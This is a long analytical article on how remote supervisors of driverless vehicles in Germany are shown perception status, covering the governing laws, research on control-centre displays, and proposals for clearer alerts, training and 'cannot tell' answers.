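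Aviation alert thresholds are also unsuitable for street traffic. The 737 MAX displays its angle-of-attack alert only after the sensors have disagreed for 10 seconds. A vehicle driving at only 8 m/s covers 80 metres in that time, four times the length of the region of interest in the earlier example.

Pilots and remote assistants also read alerts under different conditions. Two pilots sit in the aircraft, follow the flight from take-off and train for that type of aircraft, whereas a remote assistant usually joins partway through a scene. An alert that pilots can handle may therefore not work in a control centre.

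Accident reports are also a biased sample. They describe flights where an alert was missing or sensors agreed on a wrong reading, but not the many flights where a disagreement alert may have helped a crew trust the right instrument and land safely. The two accidents show how such checks can fail, but not how often they fail or how much they help.

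## What do laws and standards require operators to be shown?

German law requires an automated vehicle to report faults immediately, display signals about its own functional state and send its remote operator enough data to judge a situation. The provisions on remote supervision do not mention a consistency flag. They would apply to a vehicle like the Clausthal van if it were in regular service on public roads. Britain, Japan and California have their own rules on what operators must see.

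In 2021, Germany's parliament added rules for vehicles without a driver to the Road Traffic Act, the *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909). An ordinance, the *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), adds technical and staffing requirements. Both texts are binding, and a law of 12 May 2026 amended both. The Bundesministerium der Justiz, the federal justice ministry, publishes them.

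### A blocked lane under German law

The Act calls the remote operator the technical supervisor, who must be a natural person able to deactivate the vehicle's driving function and approve manoeuvres.

Suppose a lorry is parked in a lane with a solid line beside it, so an automated shuttle can pass only by breaking a traffic rule. Under the Act and the ordinance, the case proceeds as follows:

1. The shuttle stops in the safest place it can and switches on its hazard lights. This is its minimal risk condition.
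2. It proposes a manoeuvre, such as crossing the line, and sends data with which the supervisor can judge the situation.
3. The supervisor contacts any passengers immediately, investigates what triggered the stop and whether it was necessary, and documents the result.
4. The supervisor evaluates the manoeuvre and releases it if the data are good enough to judge the situation and the manoeuvre does not endanger traffic.
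5. The shuttle carries out the manoeuvre unless doing so would endanger someone.

Under the data condition in step 4, the supervisor has no duty to release the shuttle if the video has frozen or is too blurred to show the far side of the lorry, even if cars are waiting behind it. But the Act does not specify what the data must include. It mentions neither video nor detected objects, and it sets no limit on how old a picture may be.

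The investigation in step 3 gives supervisors a legal as well as a practical reason to find out why a vehicle stopped. They can finish it quickly if they see the lorry, but will probably need much longer if they see only a red consistency flag, and passengers need attention at the same time.

German law requires automated vehicles to be able to reject an operator's advice, and American robotaxi companies have chosen to allow this in theirs. In both places, the safeguard covers only what the vehicle has detected.

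The duty to supply data is weaker when the vehicle stops for some other reason, such as an object it cannot identify, even though perception is most likely to be the problem in these cases. Under the Act, it is enough that the vehicle requests a manoeuvre from the supervisor in good time, can receive one and carries it out by itself. This shorter list does not mention data for judging the situation. The Act still requires such data indirectly, because the supervisor may release the vehicle only if the data allow a judgement. If the manufacturer sent too little, nobody could lawfully release the vehicle.

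### Monitoring, faults, status and training

| Question | Answer in German law |
|---|---|
| Must someone monitor continuously? | No in regular service; yes during tests of autonomous driving |
| Must the vehicle report faults? | Yes, immediately |
| Is a perception status specified? | Only "signals" about the equipment's own functional state |
| Is training required? | Yes, from the manufacturer |
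| Are tests of the display with operators required? | Not expressly |

In regular service, the vehicle must be able to drive without permanent monitoring, so one supervisor can look after several vehicles. The provisions on supervisors set no maximum number of vehicles. During tests of autonomous driving, a technical supervisor must be on site and monitor the vehicle permanently. A research vehicle with a new consistency check would therefore normally have someone on site who can see the street directly, so such tests provide little evidence of how well a remote operator would manage with the display alone.

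The vehicle must monitor its own equipment, including its sensors, at all times. It must enter its minimal risk condition if an impairment affects safe driving or if the radio connection breaks off. A vehicle that loses its connection while driving is therefore supposed to stop, but the law does not cover any image that remains on the supervisor's screen.

Supervisors need a degree or a state technician's qualification in a field such as mechanical, automotive or electrical engineering. They also need a driving licence and a course from the vehicle's manufacturer. They may use assistants who have at least three years' experience in transport or the motor trade. The manufacturer must retrain these assistants at least once a year, and the course ends with a practical examination that includes simulated malfunctions.

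The ordinance does not list which malfunctions the examination should cover. A dead camera is easy to simulate because the display can show that it has failed. The examination would be much more informative if both perception systems missed a pedestrian while every status entry looked normal. German law permits such an examination but does not require it.

Under the law, a single supervisor both receives the fleet's status signals and releases individual vehicles. Wolf and colleagues divide these tasks between two roles. They cite Dix and colleagues, who argue that one person cannot support a vehicle and oversee a whole fleet at the same time, because building situation awareness takes too much mental effort. A company can come close to this division by using assistants.

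### Does a consistency flag count as a status signal?

The Act requires the vehicle to display signals about its functional state to the supervisor "optically, acoustically or otherwise perceptibly", and the supervisor has to evaluate them. A consistency flag fits this description fairly well, since it indicates how the vehicle's perception is working. However, the Act does not require the vehicle to have two perception systems or to compare them. A vehicle that has one system, or has two but doesn't compare their lists, has no consistency result to display.

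Even where the software makes the comparison, it is unclear which results the vehicle must send. The vehicle has to report an impairment of its functionality immediately. A camera that has stopped working is clearly an impairment, while two slightly different estimates of a parked car's width probably are not. It is less clear whether a camera-based system is impaired if it misses a cyclist for half a second while its hardware works perfectly. Reporting every flagged disagreement could overwhelm the control centre with false alarms, but if none had to be reported, the supervisor might never learn of a persistent one.

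The duty to report also depends on the vehicle detecting the problem. The Act requires the driving system to recognise its own limits, but the system cannot report a common-cause error that its checks miss. Even if the law makes the manufacturer responsible for such an error, the supervisor may get no warning of it.

"Perceptibly" is also a modest requirement, because a small coloured lamp on one of six monitors is perceptible in principle, but an operator can miss it.

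The supervisor must deactivate the driving function immediately when the vehicle signals that this is needed. For other status signals, the supervisor must evaluate the signal and take any measures needed to keep traffic safe. A consistency flag is one of these other signals, unless the vehicle also signals that deactivation is needed. If both kinds of signal appear as the same red light, the supervisor cannot tell whether the law requires immediate deactivation or an evaluation.

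The law does not prescribe how a manufacturer must explain a flag, but the explanation could go in the operating manual or the manufacturer's training. The ordinance requires the manual to enable the supervisor to react correctly to faults, and the training must cover how the vehicle works and the supervisor's tasks. Neither the articles on supervision nor the ordinance's functional requirements oblige a manufacturer to state that green means agreement rather than correctness, or to publish how often a red flag is false.

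### When a disagreement becomes a defect

How the law classifies a perception problem can determine whether a control centre can resolve it. If a defect in the vehicle caused the stop, the ordinance requires manual driving until the defect is properly repaired, so the supervisor may not return the vehicle to automated driving before then.

Manual driving here means driving from inside or near the vehicle, not from the control centre, so a vehicle with a defect needs someone there in person. Up to walking pace, that person may use a remote control while standing no more than 6 metres from the vehicle. At higher speeds, the driver has to sit inside.

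Suppose a shuttle stops because only its LiDAR-based system has detected an object ahead. If the supervisor judges this to be a difficult traffic scene, the control centre may be able to release the shuttle. If the camera has a fault, someone has to travel to the vehicle. The article on stopped vehicles does not say how to classify a disagreement between the detection systems when the cause is unknown. A company has a financial reason to call it a traffic scene, because otherwise it has to send staff.

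If the stopped vehicle endangers traffic, the company must remove it from the road immediately. The investigation comes afterwards and uses the stored driving data. This exception makes sense on a fast road, but the data must be detailed enough to reconstruct what went wrong.

### What the stored data would show

The Act requires the company that runs a vehicle to store 13 kinds of data whenever a supervisor intervenes, and during accidents, near-accidents, unplanned lane changes and disruptions. The data include the times of released manoeuvres, system-monitoring data, the weather, network delay and bandwidth, and the commands the vehicle received from outside. The ordinance requires the release times to the second.

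After a mistake like the one in Austin, German investigators could therefore expect to find the command, the time of any release and the quality of the connection. But the German list, which the ordinance describes as exhaustive, does not include the video the supervisor saw or a record of the screen. Investigators could tell from the data that a vehicle drove on after a release, but not whether the supervisor's video was sharp or frozen.

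A consistency result might count as system-monitoring data, but the ordinance's example is a very different kind of message, an error code for a memory fault in the engine's control unit, stored with its beginning and end. Even if the vehicle stored every red flag, the record would show what the software computed, not what appeared in the control centre, a distinction that matters, as the missing alert on the Lion Air aircraft shows.

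### Which standards the ordinance names

The ordinance refers to industry standards and United Nations regulations for many subjects. Its part on interfaces between people and vehicles names none.

| Subject | Standard or regulation named |
|---|---|
| Safety of the driving function | ISO/PAS 21448 |
| Hazard analysis | ISO 26262 or ISO/PAS 21448 |
| Document management | ISO 9001 |
| Tests of collision avoidance | UN Regulation 152 |
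| Lane changes | UN Regulation 79 |
| Cybersecurity | UN Regulation 155 |
| What the supervisor sees | None |

These references have different legal effects. A manufacturer that follows ISO/PAS 21448 is treated as having met the state of the art in assessing the driving function, but it can also meet it in other ways. Parts of the UN regulations supply the pass criteria for tests or set requirements directly. The law covers the supervisor's screen only in general terms, with no test criteria and no standard that a manufacturer can follow to be treated as compliant.

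If a person has to take over the driving outside the approved area, the ordinance requires the prompt to keep growing in intensity, for example through louder tones or stronger vibrations. It contains no comparable requirement for alerting a supervisor when a vehicle's perception has degraded.

A manufacturer may hold a European type approval under Regulation (EU) 2022/1426 instead of a German operating permit. As the Act is worded, the approval replaces only the permit, so the vehicle must still meet the German list of technical requirements, including the data and status signals for the supervisor.

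The authority regulates the display through its approval of the operating area. The company that runs the vehicles must provide rooms and computer systems suitable for the supervisor's duties. It declares in its application that it meets this requirement, and the authority may ask for more information or carry out checks. If the conditions are no longer met, the authority must withdraw the approval. An inspector could object to a display that hides missing data, but would have to argue that the display is not "suitable". The ordinance's list of offences does not include providing an unsuitable display.

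### Separate rules for remote driving

A separate German regulation, the *Straßenverkehr-Fernlenk-Verordnung* (2025), covers people who steer a vehicle from a distance. The transport ministry issued it on 16 July 2025, and it was published in the Bundesgesetzblatt, Germany's law gazette. *Fernlenk-Verordnung ermöglicht teleoperiertes Fahren*, by the law firm CMS, reports that the regulation took effect on 1 December 2025 and allows trials of remote driving on public roads for five years. The regulation sets national rules on approval, technical equipment and responsibility. Wolf and colleagues' description of remote driving as prohibited in Germany is now out of date.

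GDV, the association of German insurers, objected that the draft contained very few requirements for the workstation's interface and ergonomics or for safety at work, and that these were very general. The concrete requirements were mostly carried over from those for a driver in the vehicle, such as rules on the field of view.

That criticism suggests that rules adapted from ordinary driving are likely to cover the video but leave out perception status. A driver in an ordinary car needs a clear windscreen, so a rule about the view is easy to adapt, but that driver has no use for a display showing whether the car's software has detected a pedestrian. The omission is less serious in remote driving, where the operator watches the road throughout, than in remote assistance, where the vehicle drives itself using its own perception of the scene.

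### Detailed rules or performance-based rules?

A detailed rule would prescribe what the screen must show, such as the age of the video or a mark for missing data, while a performance-based rule would prescribe what supervisors must be able to do with the screen and leave the design to the manufacturer.

In calling for more detail, GDV points to the decades of experience that aviation and other fields have with interfaces for controlling vehicles remotely. Compliance with detailed rules is also easy to check. An official can see within minutes whether a display shows the age of its data, but would need an experiment to find out whether it "enables" a judgement. In the Boeing case, a binding requirement for the missing alert would have given someone outside the company a reason to check for it.

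*Sicherer Betrieb fahrerloser automatisierter Fahrzeuge* (Scherwey, 2026) describes a detailed Swiss catalogue of requirements for remote operation. It covers each level of operation and situations such as network failures and faulty sensors, and includes 193 requirements on cybersecurity. The validation included scenarios, trials on a test track and simulated attacks on the computer systems. Although the catalogue is not a law, it shows that requirements can treat a sensor fault as a situation the whole system must handle, and that this can be tested on a track.

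Some in industry support the opposing view. *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), a position paper by Bitkom, Germany's digital industry association, calls for recurring duties to be based on risk and not favour a particular technology. Its examples concern inspections, not displays. Bitkom considers a full check every 90 days disproportionate and a daily test drive not strictly necessary, because the vehicles continuously diagnose themselves. Both duties remained in the ordinance after it was amended in May 2026.

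The argument for technological neutrality is strong for displays. A rule requiring a green and red consistency flag would suit a vehicle with two perception systems, but it would make little sense for a vehicle with only one, or with three whose outputs are combined by voting. It would also mandate a design that nobody appears to have tested with operators.

Bitkom's trust in self-diagnosis is less convincing for perception, because a display rule based only on the vehicle's diagnosis would not show operators common-cause errors that the vehicle cannot recognise.

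Performance-based rules are also hard to apply because someone has to measure the performance. A regulator could ask supervisors to decide whether to release stopped vehicles, leave a hazard out of the detected objects in some scenes, and count the wrong releases. If supervisors made no wrong releases in 300 independent hazardous scenes, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. Showing a much lower rate would take thousands of decisions, and the manufacturer might have to repeat the test whenever it changed the screen.

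German law is currently worded as openly as a performance-based rule, but it doesn't set a measure for the supervisor's performance. The ordinance requires evidence that the vehicle is safer than one with a human driver and that its perception withstands disturbed sensor data, and it allows testers to introduce artificial faults. It also requires every requirement relevant to autonomous driving to be checked, at least in simulation, which could be read to include the data sent to the supervisor. But it describes these tests as putting a vehicle into a traffic situation, and the pass marks are for braking, distances and lane changes. None of them covers how well a supervisor decides from a screen whether the vehicle may drive on.

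## How should perception status be displayed?

Control-centre designers must decide who receives the result of a consistency check. One view is that it belongs on the operator's screen, because the person who releases a stopped vehicle needs to know why it stopped. The opposing view is that monitor outputs are engineering signals, so the vehicle should act on them without involving the operator, and developers can study the recordings later.

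### Should operators see the flags at all?

The argument for showing operators when two perception systems disagree is that the software cannot tell which one is right, but a person looking at the picture often can. In the Clausthal car park, for example, anyone watching the video could see that the supposed truck was a box with a poster on it.

An operator who knows which object is in doubt can also correct the vehicle's perception of it. *Survey on Teleoperation Concepts for Automated Vehicles* (2022) describes perception modification, a proposal by Feiler and Diermeyer. The vehicle sends its object list and a grid map of its surroundings, and the control centre overlays them with video. The operator draws a polygon around the doubtful object, and the driving system then treats that area as either free space or an obstacle. *Evaluation of Teleoperation Concepts to solve Automated Vehicle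 Disengagements* (2024) presents this as a remedy for false detections that keep a vehicle from continuing.

The driving system can normally reject an operator's suggested path if it detects something there. Once the operator has marked the area as free, the system presumably no longer rejects a path because of the marked object, so a wrong correction is more dangerous than a wrong suggestion. *Guiding, not Driving* (Tener and Lanir, 2025) proposes that operators should be able to overrule the vehicle about a shadow but not about a clear physical obstacle. This rule is sensible, but it doesn't help when the operator and the vehicle disagree about whether something is a shadow or an obstacle.

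One argument against showing flags is that the vehicle may travel too far before an operator can respond. At 8 m/s, it covers 24 metres in the three seconds an operator might need to find the right video. The 2026 Clausthal design therefore leaves the first response to software. According to Aslam and colleagues, the control centre receives an alert when the vehicle cannot resolve the problem itself.

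Expert opinion gives this side some support. In Wolf and Diermeyer's study, the four experts who considered remote assistance rated a permanent explanation of the AI's behaviour at 0.50 out of 2, even lower than sensor quality. But the five who considered remote driving rated an explanation at 1.40 for the moment when the operator takes over.

Keeping the flags from operators creates a problem when the vehicle is due to take back responsibility. In the Clausthal design, this happens only after the operator confirms that the issue is resolved. An operator who doesn't know that two systems disagree about a person beside a van cannot meaningfully give that confirmation.

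Most of the conflict disappears if what the operator sees depends on whether the vehicle is moving. A moving vehicle should respond to disagreements itself and log them. Once it has stopped and a person must decide whether it may continue, the display should show that person what is unresolved.

It is harder to decide whether to show agreement at that point. In the earlier invented example, a green flag during a request still left a 5% chance of an error, and it could discourage the operator from looking. One compromise is to show the plain video first, ask the operator what is in the vehicle's path, and then show what the two systems detected. This adds a few seconds to each request. It should make the operator's judgement more independent of the software's, although this is inferred from research on automation bias and has not been tested.

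### Watching several vehicles

Someone monitoring a fleet mainly has to find the vehicle that needs help. The screen can leave out brief disagreements within the perception system and list vehicles by urgency, with the reason for each stop and how long it has lasted.

In *Do Not Adjust Your Set!*, Bogg and Birrell (2026) tested a screen with some of these features. Their 24 participants acted as remote monitors in four 15-minute trials, watching three, five, seven or nine simulated vehicles on a 50-inch monitor. For each vehicle, the screen showed forward video, a text message giving the reason for a stop, and a timer showing how long the stop had lasted. Participants had to identify stuck vehicles and hand them over to an imaginary colleague.

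A coloured border around each video showed the vehicle's own assessment. Green meant the vehicle was moving. Amber appeared after it had stood still for 10 seconds and meant the stop was probably temporary. Red meant the vehicle could not determine whether it would be able to move again.

In the last event of each trial, one vehicle stood still for much longer than 10 seconds, but its border did not turn amber. In half of these events the vehicle was in a situation designed to prompt an intervention, and in the other half it needed no help. Participants intervened more often without the alert, both when the vehicle needed help (p = 0.004) and when it did not (p = 0.002). Bogg and Birrell had expected them to miss more problems.

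Bogg and Birrell conclude that the amber border reassured people that waiting was acceptable. It prevented needless interventions, but apparently also some useful ones. The paper plots the rates but doesn't give the numbers, so it is hard to judge whether the benefit outweighs the harm.

The design allows another explanation. Participants had seen amber borders throughout the trial, and the border was always missing at the end. They may have taken its absence for a fault, which would reasonably lead them to intervene. People who had never seen an amber border might behave differently.

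More than half (53.7%) of the needless interventions concerned passengers getting in or out. These stops lasted 45 seconds on average, and participants could not see whether anything was happening. Traffic lights accounted for another 22.4%. Across events, the chance of an intervention rose strongly with the length of the stop (r = 0.83). If that calculation included the events where help was needed, part of the correlation comes from the study's design, because those events were also longer.

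Participants valued the timer, but a timer alone may add to the pressure to act. The timer should appear with a current reason, such as "Passengers boarding, door open, 40 s". Some participants suggested such updates or a camera inside the vehicle.

The text messages had the strongest effect. When a vehicle requested an intervention, participants intervened 92% of the time, and when it did not, they held back 94% of the time. These figures don't show how well participants would recognise a wrong message. An operator who depends this much on the vehicle's requests will probably overlook a vehicle that has not detected its own problem.

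For this reason, one of Bogg and Birrell's recommendations seems risky. They suggest that the vehicle confirm when everything is as expected and send no message when it is unsure. An operator who received no message then couldn't tell whether the vehicle was unsure or the connection was broken. A separate "Vehicle unsure" message would avoid this confusion.

### Would a graded alarm help?

A likelihood alarm has several levels that indicate how probable a problem is, instead of only on and off. The coloured border is one example, since amber and red stand for different probabilities that the vehicle is stuck. For a consistency check, the software could base the level on the size and duration of the disagreement.

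In the earlier example of a million checks, 800 of the 10,790 red flags pointed to an error. Suppose a stricter threshold separates the flags into two levels as follows (these numbers are also invented).

| Level | Errors | False alarms | Chance of an error in ordinary driving | Chance of an error during a request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probable | 600 | 400 | 60% | Over 99% |
| Possible | 200 | 9,590 | 2% | 84% |

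If only the upper level interrupts the person monitoring the fleet, interruptions fall by about 90%, and most of the remaining ones are justified. However, a quarter of the detected errors are then in the lower level, which people may learn to ignore.

The last column applies the same detection and false-alarm rates to the earlier assumption that 20% of requests for help involve an error. "Possible" then means an error in 84% of cases, not 2%. An operator who had learned during monitoring that "possible" rarely means an error would be badly misled when deciding whether to release a stopped vehicle. Graded alarms are therefore better suited to sorting a fleet than to making that decision. Designers who use the same levels for both tasks need to calculate them separately, from error rates measured in each situation.

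### Stopping can clear the flag

For a release, the display has to cover the area the vehicle is about to enter. A region of interest based on current speed may not include all of that area, as an example with the formula from *Detecting What Matters* shows.

A shuttle is driving at 8 m/s. With a minimum distance of 5 metres, its region reaches 21 metres ahead. A pedestrian is standing in the road, and only the LiDAR-based system detects her. Half a second after the region reaches her, the timeout expires and the flag turns red. The shuttle is then 17 metres from her. It brakes at 5 m/s² and stops about 11 metres away from her.

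At a standstill, the formula gives a region of only 5 metres. The pedestrian is now outside it, so both filtered lists are empty and the validator returns "consistent". The flag turns green while she is still in the road and the camera-based system still has not detected her.

The Clausthal software calculates its region differently, but the region's size also depends on speed and braking distance, so a similar effect is possible. A designer could prevent this by keeping the disagreement on the screen until someone has dealt with it, or by calculating the region for the manoeuvre the operator is about to approve. If the shuttle is going to continue at 8 m/s, the comparison should again cover 21 metres along its planned path.

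### Five states in place of three colours

The following states keep apart situations that the three colours combine. The software goes down the table and displays the first one that applies.

| State | When it applies | Sign and wording on the screen |
|---|---|---|
| No current data | The video or one of the lists is too old | Crossed-out clock, "No current data: video 6 s old" |
| Disagreement | An object in the area has no counterpart after the timeout | ≠ sign, "Camera and LiDAR disagree: 1 object" |
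| Not compared | The check is off, one system does not cover the area, or the timeout is still running | Dashed outline, "Not compared" |
| Nothing detected | Both lists are current and contain no object in the area | Empty frame, "Nothing detected: check the picture" |
| Confirmed agreement | Every object in the area has a counterpart | = sign, "Both detect: pedestrian, 11 m" |

The wording for agreement avoids "confirmed", which an operator could take to mean that the detection is correct. It also names the object, because agreement can mean that both systems detect someone standing in the way. An object outside the comparison area is labelled "Not compared" so that it does not appear to have passed the check.

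The control centre's computer has to calculate the age of the data itself by comparing the recording time with the current time, so the clocks in the vehicle and the control centre must match. How old the data can be depends on what the operator is deciding. A picture that is two seconds old may be good enough to recognise a closed road, but it may be too old to confirm that the vehicle's path is clear, because a child can run 6 metres in that time.

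Every state has a sign and text, so the display still works for operators who cannot reliably distinguish red from green. Colour can make a state easier to find, but its meaning is not always obvious because interfaces use the same colour differently. Green on the Clausthal flag means that two lists are consistent, while on Bogg and Birrell's border it means that the vehicle is moving. Wolf and Diermeyer's interface has a green tint while the vehicle drives itself, and Tener and Lanir use green for the successful end of an interaction.

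Green can be ambiguous even on a single screen. In the 2024 Clausthal interface, Aslam and colleagues used it for the flag, the boxes around detected objects and part of the region of interest. Red can also be ambiguous. In Tener and Lanir's prototype, a virtual red wall in front of the vehicle shows that it is braking, while a red alert generally indicates a problem that the vehicle cannot resolve.

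### The same street with both displays

The shuttle and pedestrian example shows how the single flag differs from the separate states. It assumes that the single flag uses the speed-based region and keeps its last colour when the connection fails. The display with separate states calculates the region for the planned manoeuvre instead.

| Moment | Single flag | Redrawn status |
|---|---|---|
| Shuttle driving, pedestrian 40 m ahead | Green | Nothing detected within 21 m; one object beyond, not compared |
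| Pedestrian 17 m ahead, timeout expired | Red | Disagreement: LiDAR detects a pedestrian, camera does not |
| Shuttle stopped, pedestrian 11 m ahead | Green | Disagreement: same pedestrian, in the planned path |
| Connection lost for 6 seconds | Green, left over | No current data: video 6 s old |
| Connection restored, both systems detect her | Green | Both detect: pedestrian, 11 m, in the planned path |

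The single flag is green in four of the five rows, but the road is not clear in any of them. In the last row, the check works and both systems are right, but the shuttle still must not drive on.

When the operator opens the request, a status line is not enough. For the stopped shuttle, the screen should also contain:

- **The disputed object:** a thin outline on the video, 11 metres ahead.
- **What each system reports:** no object from the camera-based system; from the LiDAR-based system, a pedestrian 0.5 metres wide and 1.7 metres tall.
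- **The area compared:** its boundary on the road, ending 21 metres ahead.
- **The age of the data:** 0.3 seconds for the video and 0.2 seconds for both lists.
- **The unprocessed picture:** an enlarged section of the camera image without boxes, next to the laser points from the same place.

Most of this information is already available. In the 2024 version, the control centre receives both object lists along with the flag, and the algorithm marks every object that has a counterpart. The software would also have to record why a match failed, such as a 0.6-metre difference in width. An operator could then dismiss a harmless difference quickly without assuming that every disagreement is harmless.

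The list leaves out the confidence score, although the object lists contain one. In the image experiments by Gottschalk and colleagues, the networks' errors coincided most closely when the networks were most certain. A high score next to an object could therefore reassure the operator in the cases where agreement between networks is least reliable.

### Where to put it

Three of the 14 participants in Tener and Lanir's study said the video draws so much attention that an operator might miss a warning at the edge of the screen. All 14 had worked with remotely operated vehicles or helped to develop them, but they clicked through a prototype at their own pace, so the study recorded their expectations, not how many warnings they missed. Their comments still support marking the disputed object on the video itself rather than only in a status list.

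Outlining one object can draw the operator's attention away from others. The operator should be able to hide all outlines with one button, and the enlarged picture should never have any. Marking only the disputed object is also better than drawing boxes around everything in the street.

A combined view built from several sensors must not replace the camera feeds. One of Tener and Lanir's participants, who had introduced a similar view in his business, said that its users stopped looking at the camera feeds. Those users would have no way to spot a pedestrian whom every sensor system had missed.

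Showing camera and LiDAR data side by side seems more promising. In *Revisiting Direct Control* (Kuczma, Tadeja and Nowicki, 2026), 18 people, mostly students, remotely steered a car-sized vehicle around an obstacle course about 40 metres long. Each person used three displays: camera video, LiDAR points, and a combined screen with front video and an overhead view of the LiDAR points. Driving times were significantly shorter with the combined screen, which scored 77.9 out of 100 for usability. Participants also found it significantly less demanding than LiDAR points alone.

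This test involved remote driving around stationary obstacles, with the operators in the same car park as the vehicle. Knowing an obstacle's exact distance helps with steering but may matter less for recognising what the obstacle is. An earlier study by Boker and Lanir, in which 150 people watched scenes without driving, found that a view from above sometimes made important features harder to detect. Someone deciding on a release is closer to watching than to driving, so the laser points should support the camera picture and take up less space than the picture.

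### Showing uncertainty and giving reasons

Experiments with people inside vehicles suggest that the form of an uncertainty display matters. *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (2026) summarises two of them. In one, a simple symbol with human features increased situation awareness and trust. In the other, by Helldin and colleagues, abstract bars led people to take control sooner but trust the automation less.

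Lower trust can be appropriate, because people should rely on the automation less and prepare to act when it really is uncertain. A control centre needs operators to trust correct detections and question wrong ones, so neither raising nor lowering trust overall is a suitable goal.

According to the same summary, abstract displays can hide the source of the uncertainty. A driver who sees a bar at 60% cannot tell whether the problem is fog or an unfamiliar object. In another in-vehicle experiment, overlays that coloured parts of the scene according to what the software had recognised improved situation awareness without changing trust or mental effort. This agrees with Graf's small test of warning symbols on remote video, in which people also saw where the software was probably wrong.

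A driver can look up from such a display at the real street, and a passenger usually has nothing to decide, but a remote operator must decide from the screen alone. The in-vehicle results therefore justify testing located warnings in control centres, but they do not show that the warnings would prevent wrong releases there.

Written reasons need the same precision. Unlike "Perception problem", a message such as "Stopped: only LiDAR detects an object 11 m ahead" shows the operator where to look, without implying which system is right. The text should state what the software measured, without guesses about the cause. "Camera probably dirty" would be useful if true, but an operator who accepts it might dismiss the accompanying LiDAR detection.

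### Practising with wrong flags

Even a well-worded signal cannot show operators how often it is wrong, and in their daily work they seldom find out about errors that both systems miss. Training can give them this experience with recorded scenes in which the instructors know what was actually there.

A training session could include an agreement on the wrong class, an empty list with a cyclist in the picture, a disagreement over the width of a parked van, and a frozen video with the last status still beside it. The trainee releases the vehicle, holds it or asks for help, and then sees what was really there. Without feedback after each decision, trainees could repeat the same mistake throughout the session. A good part of the scenes must show correct flags, and the instructor should count needless holds as well as wrong releases. Otherwise, a trainee could pass by distrusting everything.

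Choosing how many wrong flags to include in a training session is difficult because a realistic number is too small to assess a trainee. If 5% of green flags during requests hide an error, a session with 60 green flags contains three such cases. A careful trainee who notices 90% of these errors would catch all three 73% of the time, while a careless one who notices half would do so about 13% of the time.

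With 20 wrong green flags, the assessment would be much more reliable, but trainees might come away thinking that a third of green flags are wrong. Instructors can reduce this risk by running the assessment separately, telling trainees the error rates measured in service, and ending with a block in which errors are as rare as they are at work. New software changes these rates, so operators would need a shorter version of the training after each major update.

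Bogg and Birrell's results are a reason to test such training before relying on it. They expected a missing alert to make people intervene less, but people intervened more. Deliberately wrong flags could also have an unexpected effect, such as making operators so cautious that vehicles block the road for longer.

### Letting operators answer "cannot tell"

A clearer version of the robotaxi's school-bus question in Austin would ask one thing at a time and put the consequence on each button:

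| Question | Answer | What the vehicle does |
|---|---|---|
| Are the bus's red lights flashing or its stop arms out? | Yes | Waits |
| | No | Drives past the bus |
| | Cannot tell | Waits while a colleague looks |

The same form works for a disputed object. The question would be "Is anyone or anything in the outlined area?", and "No" would carry the warning that the vehicle will drive through it. Perception modification also needs an option for operators who cannot make out the object. In the version that Tener and Lanir describe, the operator labels a selected object as free space, a static object or a dynamic object, so an operator who cannot tell would have to guess or leave the task unfinished.

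Tener and Lanir's participants noticed that commands were similarly unclear. One asked whether "Progress Slowly" would make the vehicle move a fixed distance or creep forward and stop. He suggested showing the distance on the video, which would also help with releases.

When an operator answers "cannot tell", the system must bring in a colleague, a sharper still image or another camera angle, or operators will avoid that answer. Bogg and Birrell attribute some needless interventions to action bias, a preference for doing something over waiting, and an answer that brings help is also an action. The colleague should not see the first operator's guess, because it could influence the second judgement.

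The extra work is manageable if operators don't answer "cannot tell" too often. In the earlier example, 20 requests an hour took up 17% of one operator's time. If two of those requests end in "cannot tell" and each of the two needs a further 162 seconds, as unexplained problems did in the trials by Scholtz and colleagues, the load rises to 26%. At ten such answers an hour it would reach 62%, and the control centre would have to improve its cameras or connections, or send fewer of these scenes to operators.

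A vehicle stopped in a fast lane is in danger while two people study a blurred picture, so in that situation the prompt should also offer a short move to the shoulder, if the vehicle can confirm that the way is clear, or a call to nearby staff. If nobody answers, the vehicle should stay where it is and the request should move up the queue, and the system must never treat an expired prompt as permission to drive.
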